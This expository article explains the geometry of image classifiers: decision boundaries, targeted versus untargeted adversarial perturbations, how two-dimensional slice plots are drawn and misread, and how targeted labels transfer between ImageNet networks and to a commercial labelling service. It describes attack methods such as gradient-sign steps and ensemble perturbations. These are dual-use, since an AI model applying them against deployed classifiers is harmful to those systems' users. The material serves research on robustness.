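# Decision boundaries of image classifiers along adversarial directions, and the shape of targeted regions

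## Class regions, decision boundaries and targeted perturbations

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "sandwich" or "sea snake". For more than a decade, the most accurate classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations whose parameters come from training on labelled examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a change too slight for a person to notice could make such a network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. They called the altered images adversarial examples. They could also choose the wrong label in advance, and in one set of demonstrations the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

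A classifier assigns a label to every possible image, most of which look like static, so it divides the space of images into regions, one for each label. An adversarial example is an image close to an ordinary photograph but across a decision boundary. Research on the geometry of classifiers concerns where these boundaries lie near ordinary images and what shape the region of a particular wrong label has there.

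### Images as points

A colour image of $h \times w$ pixels has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), or $3hw$ numbers. An image of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for large classifiers, has 150,528 numbers, and a 32×32 thumbnail has 3,072. These numbers, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point $x$ in a space of $d = 3hw$ dimensions, where nearby points are images that differ little.

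Papers measure brightness on different scales. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lets each coordinate run from 0 to 1, while *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files, so a distance on the second scale is 255 times the same distance on the first. Image files store only whole-number brightness levels, so they occupy a grid of points in the space. Most geometric work ignores this grid. Carlini and Wagner search the continuous space and round at the end, which slightly worsens the result. On the 0 to 1 scale, valid images lie within the cube where every coordinate is between 0 and 1, but a network also computes labels for points outside it, such as those with negative brightness values.

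### From scores to regions

For each class $k$ the network computes a score $f_k(x)$, the logit. A final operation called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the highest logit decides the label:

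$$\hat{k}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_k f_k(x).$$

The class region $R_i$ is the set of all points $x$ with $\hat{k}(x) = i$. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) describes the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of points $z$ where the two logits are equal, $F(z) = f_i(z) - f_j(z) = 0$. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) adds the condition that these logits must also be the highest. This matters when there are more than two classes, because a tie between lower logits does not affect the label.

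A toy classifier makes this concrete. Take "images" of two pixels, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and three classes with logits

$$f_{\text{cat}} = 0, \qquad f_{\text{dog}} = x_1 - 0.6, \qquad f_{\text{ship}} = x_2 - 0.9.$$

At the point (0.5, 0.5) the cat, dog and ship logits are 0, −0.1 and −0.4, so the label is "cat". The cat region is the rectangle where $x_1 < 0.6$ and $x_2 < 0.9$, which covers 54% of the unit square. The dog region covers 39.5% and takes up most of the right-hand side, and the ship region is a strip along the top that covers the remaining 6.5%. At (0.2, 0.5) the dog and ship logits tie at −0.4, but no boundary passes through this point because it lies well inside the cat region.

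In the toy example, the boundaries are line segments. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a boundary is a surface of $d - 1$ dimensions, and with a neural network it may be curved. For a 224×224 colour image, the boundary has 150,527 dimensions. The gradient of $F$, the direction in which $F$ rises fastest, is perpendicular to the boundary at every point on it. A classifier with 1,000 classes could in principle have a boundary for each of the 499,500 pairs of classes, although two regions need not touch. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in their review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, that nobody can write down the regions in closed form for most networks used in practice. Researchers therefore study the regions by searching for nearby boundary points or by plotting two-dimensional slices of the input space, coloured by label.

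### Two kinds of perturbation

A perturbation $r$ is a change added to an image, giving the new point $x + r$. An untargeted perturbation only has to move the image out of its own class region, and the smallest one solves

$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x + r) \neq \hat{k}(x).$$

A targeted perturbation has to reach the region of one class $t$ that the attacker has chosen beforehand:

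$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x + r) = t.$$

Here $\|r\|$ is some measure of the size of $r$. If $x + r$ must be a valid image, each of its coordinates must also lie between 0 and 1. The targeted version came first in this literature, in the work of Szegedy and colleagues. Some authors, including Liu and colleagues, write "non-targeted" and require a label different from the true one rather than from the network's original one. The two requirements are equivalent for images that the network classifies correctly, which these studies normally use.

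The target region is the class region of $t$, or the part of it near $x$. The size of the smallest untargeted perturbation is the distance from $x to the nearest point of any other region, and the size of the smallest targeted perturbation is the distance from $x$ to the target region. The untargeted distance is therefore the minimum of the targeted distances over all wrong classes, so a chosen wrong class is always at least as far away as the nearest one. In the toy classifier, the point (0.5, 0.5) lies 0.1 from the dog region and 0.4 from the ship region, so its untargeted distance is 0.1, and a perturbation targeting "ship" must be four times as large. Experiments are needed to find out how much farther away a chosen class is and what its region looks like near the point where the perturbation enters it.

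The choice of target affects the results a study reports. In their average case, Carlini and Wagner pick the target at random from the wrong classes. In their best and worst cases, they attack all the wrong classes and keep the easiest or the hardest. When there are 1,000 classes, they attack only a sample of 100 targets.

For a real network, all such distances are estimates. Szegedy and colleagues noted that the exact minimum is hard to compute, so search algorithms approximate it. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance, because the target region is at least as close as the point the attack found. A failed attack proves very little, because the region may lie where the algorithm did not search. Other attacks fix a maximum perturbation size $\epsilon$ and search within that limit for the most damaging perturbation, rather than the smallest one that works. They can end deep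 inside the region of a wrong class, so their results are less useful for locating the boundary.

### How large is a small change?

Two measures of size recur throughout the literature. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For a perturbation of three coordinates, $r = (0.3, -0.4, 0)$,

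$$\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{0.09 + 0.16 + 0} = 0.5, \qquad \|r\|_\infty = 0.4.$$

The $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ norms of a perturbation are similar in three dimensions but can differ greatly in the 150,528 dimensions of a 224×224 color image. If every coordinate of such an image shifts by one brightness level, 1/255, the change has an $L_\infty$ norm of about 0.004 but an $L_2$ norm of $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255$, or about 1.52. Turning a single coordinate from fully off to fully on has an $L_2$ norm of only 1, so the one-level shift is larger in $L_2$ even though nobody can see it. The same shift on a 32×32 image has an $L_2$ norm of only 0.22, so $L_2$ distances from images of different sizes cannot be compared without correction.

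Liu and colleagues correct for image size by using the root mean square deviation, the $L_2$ norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$, on the 0 to 255 scale. Many of their perturbations have a deviation of about 23 levels, or an $L_2$ norm of about 35 on the 0 to 1 scale for a 224×224 image. They chose perturbations this large because the much smaller ones that fooled one network seldom fooled another. The distance described as "near the image" can therefore differ widely between papers.

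Neither norm matches human perception. Carlini and Wagner say this of every distance measure they use, and they decline to rank the measures. For studying geometry, though, $L_2$ has an advantage. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues explain that the smallest $L_2$ perturbation ends on the boundary and meets it at a right angle, so it gives both the distance to the boundary and the boundary's orientation at that point. They concede that an attacker limited by $L_2$ length is not very realistic.

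Whether a perturbation changes a classifier's label depends far more on its direction than on its length. Szegedy and colleagues tested small networks that read handwritten digits. Perturbations with a root mean square size of about 0.06, on the 0 to 1 scale, reduced the attacked network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 left the digits barely legible to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. An adversarial direction is one in which a short step changes the label, and a randomly drawn direction is almost never adversarial.

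### Gradients, attacks and training

Attack algorithms find adversarial directions using a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label $y$. The loss is 0.14 when this probability is 0.87, and about 2.1 when it is 0.12. Training computes how the loss changes with the network's parameters $\theta$, while an attacker holds the parameters fixed and computes how the loss changes with the image. The gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ has one entry per coordinate of the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate grows.

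The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set

$$r = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

which moves every coordinate by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This fast gradient sign method uses the whole of an $L_\infty$ allowance at once. In their best-known illustration $\epsilon$ was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after the network's own rescaling, and that sufficed to change the label of a photograph. For a targeted attack the sign flips: the step goes against the gradient of the loss computed for the target label $t$, so that $t$ becomes more probable. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many small steps, works out a new gradient after each and pulls the image back whenever it strays beyond the limit.

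The same gradients enter into one of the two ways of training that later comparisons rely on. Natural training uses unaltered images with their correct labels and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss. In symbols, it seeks

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, L(\theta, x, y),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images and labels.

Adversarial training first perturbs each image, within a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, so as to raise the loss as far as possible, and then adjusts $\theta$ on the perturbed image with its correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimum over a maximum,

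$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

and took for $S$ all perturbations up to a given $L_\infty$ norm.

### The datasets and the networks

Most measurements of class regions come from two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The version of ImageNet that nearly everyone uses has 1,000 classes and, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016), more than 1.2 million images. It became prominent through a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) recounts the competition's history. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes. The number of classes matters here as much as the number of pixels, because a targeted perturbation has nine possible wrong labels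 to aim for on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

Four families of network recur. The first three are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image and then across the outputs of earlier filters.

- VGG is a plain stack of such layers, 16 of them with adjustable weights in the version called VGG-16.
- GoogLeNet runs filters of several sizes side by side within each block and joins their outputs; Inception v3 is a later member of the family.
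- ResNet adds the input of each block to its output, a shortcut that makes very deep networks trainable; the number in a name such as ResNet-152 counts the layers.
- A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and lets every patch draw on information from every other, through an operation called attention.

Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and needed an average $L_2$ norm of 0.32 for an untargeted perturbation, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely class. Their targeted attack always succeeded. Even a norm of 2.22 is a root mean square change of only about one brightness level, so the targeted region is close to the image. Yet when Liu and colleagues coloured a plane through one photograph by label for each of five networks, no network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 labels. These results raise the question of why some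 wrong label is so easy to find near an image, while a label chosen beforehand, though also nearby, may occupy only a small, odd-shaped patch of a plane through the image, or none of it.

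## How a two-dimensional slice is drawn and what it can show

A slice coloured by label shows class regions directly, but it covers only two dimensions out of thousands, and two planes through the same photograph can look very different. The size and shape of a target region in a slice therefore mean little unless the reader knows how the researcher chose the plane.

### Drawing the plane

A slice needs an image $x$ and two direction vectors $a$ and $b$, for example two perturbations of $x$. These vectors normally differ in length and do not meet at a right angle. The Gram–Schmidt process replaces them with two perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same plane:

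$$\delta_1 = \frac{a}{\|a\|}, \qquad b' = b - (b \cdot \delta_1)\,\delta_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \frac{b'}{\|b'\|}.$$

Here $b \cdot \delta_1$ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and it measures how far $b$ reaches along $\delta_1$. Subtracting that part leaves only what is perpendicular to $\delta_1$. Every point of the plane then has the form

$$z(u, v) = x + u\,\delta_1 + v\,\delta_2$$

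and lies at an $L_2$ distance of $\sqrt{u^2 + v^2}$ from $x$, so distances on the picture are true distances in image space.

The researcher then picks a range for $u$ and $v$, lays a grid over it, runs the network at every grid point and colours each point by its predicted label. If both coordinates run from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, the grid has 41 points a side and the network labels 1,681 images. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses a grid with this many points.

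Some grid points fall outside the cube of valid images. The plane intersects the cube in a polygon, and Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, shade everything outside it, which can be most of the picture. When they searched for the boundary around handwritten digits, within sets of six perpendicular adversarial directions and their combinations, the boundary lay outside the valid range 90% of the time for a naturally trained network. They suspect this happens because the digit images already sit very close to the edge of the cube.

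Another way to deal with invalid points is clipping, which sets every value above 1 to 1 and every value below 0 to 0. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* does this. Clipping makes every point a valid image, but it bends the plane. Suppose two coordinates of an image are 0.9 and 0.5, and a perturbation adds 0.3 to each. The sum is (1.2, 0.8), which clipping turns into (1.0, 0.8), so the actual change is (0.1, 0.3), which points in a different direction from the intended (0.3, 0.3). Paiton and colleagues recreated two earlier procedures that clipped after adding perpendicular vectors to an image. On 100 images of digits, no pair of vectors was still perpendicular after clipping.

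The simplest measurement from the finished picture is the number of different labels, which is a minimum because a finer grid may reveal more. The area of a label is the number of its grid points multiplied by the area of one grid cell. The share of the picture that a label fills depends on how far the picture extends, so shares are comparable only between pictures of the same extent. For example, if a straight boundary passes 0.3 from $x$, parallel to one side of a square picture centred on $x$, the region beyond it fills 20% of a picture that extends 0.5 from $x$ in each direction and 45% of one that extends 3.

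The width of a region along an axis is the length of the stretch over which its label holds. Adversarial images on one line can come from several separate stretches, so Liu and colleagues searched along lines in small fixed steps. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the distance between a correctly labelled point and a wrongly labelled one, is much faster but finds only one crossing. Paiton and colleagues used binary search, so their method cannot detect whether the label changes back farther out.

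### Choosing the two directions

The oldest common choice of axes pairs an adversarial direction with a perpendicular one, usually random. Researchers call these slices church window plots, because the blocks of colour resemble stained glass. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow drew them in a 2016 chapter, *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*. White traditionally marks the correct class, according to *DeepAdversaries* (2021), which applies the idea to classifiers of galaxy images. For its own axes, *DeepAdversaries* instead uses two specific perturbations, a change to one pixel and added noise. It also rescales both axes to run from −1 to 1 for each image, which it says makes plots of different images hard to compare.

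The gradient of the loss is a convenient adversarial direction because it takes a single computation. But it varies from point to point, so *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* averages the gradients at ten slightly noisy copies of the image and uses the average as the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is the component of the image's own gradient orthogonal to the horizontal axis, obtained by Gram–Schmidt. The picture looks much like a church window plot, although neither axis is random.

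A slice along the gradient may miss the region of a particular wrong class. To see that region, a researcher can use a targeted perturbation as one axis, or two with different targets as both axes. The slice then contains each target region by construction, so a region's presence confirms only that the attack worked. The useful information is how wide each region is and what surrounds it.

Two targeted perturbations $r_1$ and $r_2$ are seldom perpendicular. Suppose that the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, and let $r_1$ set the horizontal axis. The part of $r_2$ along that axis has length $0.3\,\|r_2\|$, and the perpendicular part has length

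$$\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2}\;\|r_2\| \approx 0.95\,\|r_2\|.$$

The second adversarial image therefore sits at $(0.3, 0.95)$ times $\|r_2\|$, to the right of the vertical axis. If $\|r_2\|$ is 1.2, its coordinates are 0.36 and 1.14. The point on the vertical axis at height 1.14 is a different image, and the network may well label it differently. If $r_2$ is the shortest perturbation to its target and the boundary is flat, the vertical axis enters the target region at $\|r_2\|/0.95$, about 5% farther out than the adversarial image. If the target region is only a small pocket around the adversarial image, the axis might miss it. Swapping the roles of $r_1$ and $r_2$ keeps the same plane but changes the picture's orientation, so widths measured along the axes also change.

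Paiton and colleagues avoid the problem by searching for perturbations that are perpendicular from the start. Their algorithm first looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. It finds up to 50 for each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, and each perturbed image must stay within the valid range. In a plane through two of these directions, both adversarial images lie on the axes. Because the search is untargeted, the plane shows whichever wrong classes are close, and these may not include a class chosen in advance.

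A plane can also pass through three images. *Model X-ray* (2024), which uses slices to detect networks with hidden backdoors, constructs such a plane by subtracting the first image from the other two, applying Gram–Schmidt to the two differences, and extending the axes somewhat beyond the images. If all three are ordinary photographs, the points in the triangle between them are blends of the three. The same plane can be used for any network, so it is suitable for comparing them. It is a poor place to look for adversarial examples, though. Two 32×32 photographs that differ by a quarter of the brightness range in a typical coordinate are about 14 apart in $L_2$ norm, while the nearest point with a wrong label may be only a small fraction of 1 away from a photograph, in a direction the plane does not contain.

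In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) plotted the plane through a clean photograph, a noisy copy that the network misclassified, and a targeted adversarial example. Their first two slices, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, show the noisy copy and the adversarial example in one connected area behind a nearly straight boundary. They take this as support for a simple model in which the misclassified points near an image fill everything on the far side of a flat surface.

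Their appendix shows more clearly how much the picture depends on the choice of plane, using many slices around a single CIFAR-10 image. The nearest error they found was 0.12 from the image, and a slice through that error shows the boundary passing close by. In a slice through the same image and two noisy errors, the boundary does not seem to come near the image. Another slice contains an adversarial example and a noisy error of different classes, and it lacks the single half-plane seen in the main pictures. One plane passes through three noisy errors but not the clean image, so its central point is not the original photograph.

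### How far away a boundary appears

These differences are easiest to understand for a flat boundary. Let the boundary lie at distance $\rho$ from $x$, and let $n$ be its unit normal, the vector of length 1 that points from $x$ straight towards it. The boundary consists of the points $z$ with $n \cdot (z - x) = \rho$. Putting in the formula for a point of the slice gives

$$u\,(n \cdot \delta_1) + v\,(n \cdot \delta_2) = \rho,$$

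which is a straight line in the picture. Its distance from the centre is

$$\rho_{\text{slice}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{(n \cdot \delta_1)^2 + (n \cdot \delta_2)^2}} = \frac{\rho}{\|Pn\|},$$

where $Pn$ is the projection of $n$ onto the plane, the part of $n$ that lies in it. This projection is never longer than 1, so the boundary never appears closer than it is. It appears at its true distance only if the plane contains $n$.

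If the horizontal axis of a church window plot of a 224×224 colour image has a cosine of 0.8 with $n$, it meets the boundary at $1.25\rho$. A random vertical axis typically has a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.0026, with $n$, so moving along it barely changes the distance to the boundary. The boundary therefore appears as a line within a fraction of a degree of vertical. Any flat boundary that isn't nearly parallel to the horizontal axis will look vertical in such a plot, whatever its orientation in the other 150,526 dimensions.

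When both axes are random, the projection of $n$ onto the plane is tiny. The squared length of $n$ is 1, spread over 150,528 perpendicular directions, and the plane captures on average 2/150,528 of it. $\|Pn\|$ is therefore typically about $\sqrt{2/150{,}528}$, which puts the boundary at about $274\rho$ in the slice. If the true distance is 0.3, the boundary appears at about 82. A perturbation of that length changes a typical coordinate by a fifth of the full brightness range and pushes many coordinates out of range, so a random slice through the photograph, drawn at any sensible extent, is a single block of colour.

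Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved the general version in *Robustness of classifiers*, for an attacker limited to a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. For a linear classifier on images of $d$ dimensions, the shortest perturbation in the subspace that changes the label is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one overall. For a 224×224 image, this factor is 388 along a random line ($m = 1$) and 274 in a random slice ($m = 2$). When the subspace has 1% of the dimensions ($m = 1{,}505$), the factor is only 10, so the attacker can still change the label with a small perturbation.

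The rule was tested on real networks by dividing the measured length by the predicted one and averaging the ratio over 1,000 samples for each network. With subspaces that had a hundredth of the input's dimensions, the average ratio for VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, was 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.08. For a small network that reads digits, a hundredth is only about eight dimensions, and the average ratio was 1.05, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Both averages are close to the prediction, but individual results vary more by chance when the subspace has fewer dimensions.

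For a flat boundary and a random plane, the chance that the boundary appears at less than $k$ times $274\rho$ is very nearly $e^{-1/k^2}$. The median is about $330\rho$. One random slice in ten shows the boundary closer than $181\rho$, and one in ten farther away than $845\rho$. Because a slice has only two dimensions, two random slices of the same image could easily differ by a factor of two or more in how far away the boundary appears.

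Real boundaries bend, and the proof by Fawzi and colleagues covers curved boundaries only if they bend very little. For $m = 2$ and 150,528 dimensions, the radius of curvature must be more than 370,000 times the distance to the boundary. The rule may hold for boundaries that bend much more than this, but for two-dimensional slices the factor of 274 is best treated as a guide. A boundary that curves around the image will appear closer than the factor suggests, and one that curves away will appear farther off or not at all.

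The formula accounts for the slices that Ford and colleagues drew. With the noise in their appendix, a typical noisy copy is about 2.8 from the clean image. Suppose that two misclassified noisy copies lie right at a flat boundary 0.12 from the clean image. Each has a cosine of $0.12/2.8$, or 0.043, with the normal. Since random noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, a plane through the clean image and both copies shows the boundary at about 2. This is about 16 times the true distance, which agrees with their remark that the boundary does not appear to come close. For a random plane through a 32×32 image, the factor is $\sqrt{3{,}072/2}$, or 39, and the boundary would appear at about 4.7.

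A slice can make the nearest decision boundary look farther away than it is, even when one axis follows a successful attack. In the first ImageNet slice that Ford and colleagues show, the original image is a panda and the targeted adversarial example is 0.189 away. An untargeted attack on the same panda found an image only 0.024 away that was labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. A reader who used the slice to estimate the distance to the nearest boundary would overestimate it almost eightfold.

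### What a slice can hide

A connected region can appear as separate patches in a two-dimensional slice. A plane through a doughnut's axis, for example, meets it in two separate discs, even though the ring connects them. Two patches of "sea snake" in a slice may likewise be connected through dimensions outside the plane, so a slice cannot show that a target region is an isolated pocket. It can support a claim that a region is connected, because a path within the region on the slice also exists in the full space, at least as far as the grid can resolve it.

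A region's apparent size in the slice is also unreliable. A flat slab of thickness $w$ has width $w/\|Pn\|$ in the slice, where $n$ is the slab's unit normal and $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the plane's directions, so it looks thicker than it is unless the plane is parallel to $n$. A ball looks smaller than it is unless the plane passes through its centre. A narrow patch could therefore be the edge of a huge region that the plane barely enters, while a thin sheet cut at a shallow angle could appear as a broad patch.

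Thin regions may also fall between the grid points. With a spacing of 0.1, a straight strip 0.03 wide and parallel to an axis has a 30% chance of containing any grid points. If it contains none, its label is absent from the picture. A label that appears only as scattered dots may belong to a continuous strip running at an angle to the grid. Repeating the slice with half the spacing is a simple check, but it requires classifying four times as many points.

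Unequal axis scales can distort the shape of a boundary in a slice. Fawzi and colleagues drew planes through the shortest perturbation of an image and a random direction, for three networks. The boundaries look almost straight except at corners where the boundaries of two wrong classes meet. But the horizontal and vertical ranges differ, and the ranges also vary among the three pictures. Fawzi and colleagues warn that one boundary looks more curved because its horizontal axis covers a much shorter distance. They also point out that the curvature of a line in a slice differs from the curvature in their theory. A surface that is straight along one random direction may still bend sharply along others.

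Each point in a slice corresponds to exactly one point of image space, and anyone can run the network there to check its label. Slices are easy to confuse with projections, which take points from all over the space and assign each a place on a flat map. The best-known projection method, t-SNE, tends to keep close neighbours together, and its maps often show the classes as separate clusters. Paiton and colleagues list problems with reading decision boundaries off such maps: different images can land on the same spot, distances are distorted, and a spot on the map cannot be traced back to an image. The empty space between two clusters does not represent any particular images, so a line drawn through it is not a decision boundary.

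Selection is the hardest problem to detect from the picture itself. A slice describes one network near one image, and someone chose both the image and the plane. Paiton and colleagues drew some of their slices through the farthest boundary point they had sampled around each image. Those slices show extremes, and for typical behaviour they relied on measurements from 100 images. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, showed how far selection can go by optimising both directions of a plane until the class regions in it formed a word and a picture of a tortoise. An odd-shaped target region in a single slice is therefore weak evidence about target regions in general. The evidence is stronger if the rule for choosing the plane was fixed beforehand and the same shape appears for many images and networks.

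## Target regions in slices of ImageNet classifiers, and how far they overlap between models

Liu and colleagues coloured the same planes for five ImageNet classifiers, so their slices show how different networks label identical images. The five are ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They date from 2014 and 2015 and label between 68% and 75% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. Every slice passes through the same photograph of an anemone fish, which limits what can be concluded from them. The study also used 100 photographs to measure transfer, which occurs when a perturbation made for one network also fools another.

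### One plane, five networks

The horizontal axis of the first plane is the gradient of VGG-16's loss at the photograph, and the vertical axis is a random direction perpendicular to it. Each network gives the correct label only in a central area, which is narrower along the gradient than along the random direction on both sides of the photograph. Moving against the gradient at first makes the correct label more probable, but still leaves the correct region sooner than moving in the random direction does. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient changing direction, so that far from the photograph, moving against the original gradient no longer favours the correct label.

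Nearly all of the 1,000 labels have no target region in the plane. VGG-16 and ResNet-152 each produce 10 labels there, ResNet-50 produces 9, and ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet each produce 21. Liu and colleagues say this partly explains why single steps along a gradient produced the target label for only about 1% of images, even on the network that supplied the gradient.

Near the photograph, the networks' regions are similar. Along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong label is "orange" for all three ResNets. Farther out, the labels differ, even among the ResNets. Networks also agreed on some wrong labels across the 100 photographs. When an untargeted perturbation made for VGG-16 fooled two networks, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, depending on the pair, although 999 wrong labels were possible. Some of this agreement may come from classes that fit noisy patterns, since "jigsaw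 puzzle" was the most common wrong label for four of the five networks.

The outer boundaries of the five correct regions also align closely in this plane. VGG-16's correct region has a small hole where the network gives a wrong label. The other networks have no such hole, so a perturbation that ends there fools only VGG-16. Liu and colleagues suggest that such holes may partly explain why very small perturbations exist but seldom transfer. Like any patch in a slice, the hole may not be enclosed in the full space.

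Aligned boundaries seem hard to reconcile with another of their measurements. The average cosine between the gradients of two networks was only 0.01 to 0.04, so the gradients are almost perpendicular. But even a cosine of 0.02 is well above the 0.0026 typical of two random directions. Suppose that a ResNet's boundary is flat and its normal has a cosine of 0.02 with VGG-16's gradient. A step along that gradient then meets the boundary at

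$$\frac{1}{0.02} = 50$$

times its true distance, compared with about 388 times for a typical random direction. Carlini and Wagner's average untargeted distance for Inception v3 was equivalent to a root mean square change of about 0.16 brightness levels. Fifty times that is 8 levels.

This rough estimate fits the transfer results. After untargeted perturbations of 1 to 2 levels, the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. After steps of about 23 levels along one network's gradient, the others were correct on only 7% to 25%, compared with 67% to 86% after random noise of the same size. A larger step along one network's gradient can therefore cross another network's boundary even when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

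### A plane aimed at one wrong class

For their second plane, Liu and colleagues made a targeted perturbation using an ensemble that averaged the output probabilities of every network except ResNet-101. One axis of the plane is the direction of this perturbation, and the other is a random perpendicular direction. In this plane, a closed curve surrounds each network's target region, so moving far enough along the perturbation axis leads out of the region again.

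The target regions of the four ensemble members align well, largely because the search was for an image that all four would give the target label. ResNet-101 is more informative because it was not used in the search. It also has a target region in the plane, much smaller than the other four but with nearly the same centre.

This one photograph shows that a network can have a target region where four others have theirs, even though nobody used that network to find the place. It does not show how often this happens or how much smaller a held-out network's region usually is. ResNet-101's region is small in this plane, but its full region may not be. Liu and colleagues state no rule for choosing the anemone fish, and a photograph on which the perturbation failed to transfer might have given a different result.

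### Matching rates over 100 photographs

Liu and colleagues measured how often target labels transfer between models using the matching rate, which is the share of images perturbed for one model that another model classifies as the target label. They hand-picked one target label for each of the 100 photographs, always one far in meaning from the correct label. The table lists results by the network that classified the perturbed images. The last column counts a perturbation as successful if the target label has one of that network's five highest logits.

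| Receiving network | Made for one other network | Made for the other four | Made for the other four, target in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% | 87% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% | 86% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 32% |

Perturbations made for one network always produced the target label on that network, but did so on the others in at most 4% of cases. Gaussian noise never produced the target label on any network. The ensemble perturbations were larger, at about 31 levels compared with 23, but size does not explain their success. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the single-network perturbations to about 31 levels, the target label still appeared on other networks in only 0% to 5% of cases.

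With 100 photographs, a rate of 43% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the differences between the three ResNets mean little, but the gap between them and GoogLeNet is too large to be chance. Each held-out ResNet had two closely related models in the ensemble, while GoogLeNet had none. The slice for ResNet-101 therefore shows a favourable case, yet the perturbed image still fell outside that model's target region for 57 of the 100 photographs. In most of those 57, the target class still had one of the five highest logits, which suggests that many were near misses.

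The contrast between single networks and ensembles also appeared on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose networks and training data Liu and colleagues did not know. It returned labels close in meaning to the target for 2% of the images made for VGG-16 and 18% of those made for an ensemble. They judged closeness of meaning by eye.

### Why overlap decides whether a target label transfers

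The condition for targeted transfer is simple to state in terms of regions. Let $R_t^A$ and $R_t^B$ be the target regions of networks $A$ and $B$, and let $z$ be an image perturbed to reach class $t$ on $A$. The target label transfers exactly when

$$z \in R_t^A \cap R_t^B.$$

Untargeted transfer requires only that $z$ lie in any of $B$'s 999 regions other than the correct one. Two networks can have the same boundary around the correct region and still divide the space outside it differently among the other classes.

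Targeted and untargeted perturbations do not transfer equally well between models. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that they should if the models had similar boundaries, since one would then expect the models to make identical decisions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) infers from large shared sets of adversarial directions that the boundaries of different models do lie extremely close together. These results are compatible because the two kinds of transfer depend on different boundaries. Closeness of the kind inferred in the 2017 paper is enough for untargeted transfer, but targeted transfer also requires the boundaries between wrong classes to agree.

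A line leading away from an image shows why the size of the target region matters. Suppose that network $A$ gives the correct label up to distance 5 and the target label from 10 to 14, while network $B$ gives the correct label up to 6 and the target label from 13 to 15. $B$ mislabels every point in $A$'s target region, but gives the target label only between 13 and 14, a quarter of that region. A shift of one unit hardly affects untargeted transfer, because the set of wrongly labelled points extends so far, but it removes most of the overlap between two narrow target regions.

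The overlap shrinks further when regions are offset along more dimensions. If two boxes of equal size are offset by a tenth of their width along each of 50 perpendicular directions, they overlap by 90% along any one direction but share only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of their volume. Real target regions are not boxes, and a search does not stop at a random point inside them, so the example shows only that regions can have similar positions and still share little volume.

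The fraction that overlaps can also depend on which network's target region it is measured against. In the line example, the shared stretch is a quarter of $A$'s target region but half of $B$'s. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry in experiments with untargeted perturbations. Perturbations made for Inception v3 fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16 far less often than those made for ViT-B/16 fooled Inception v3.

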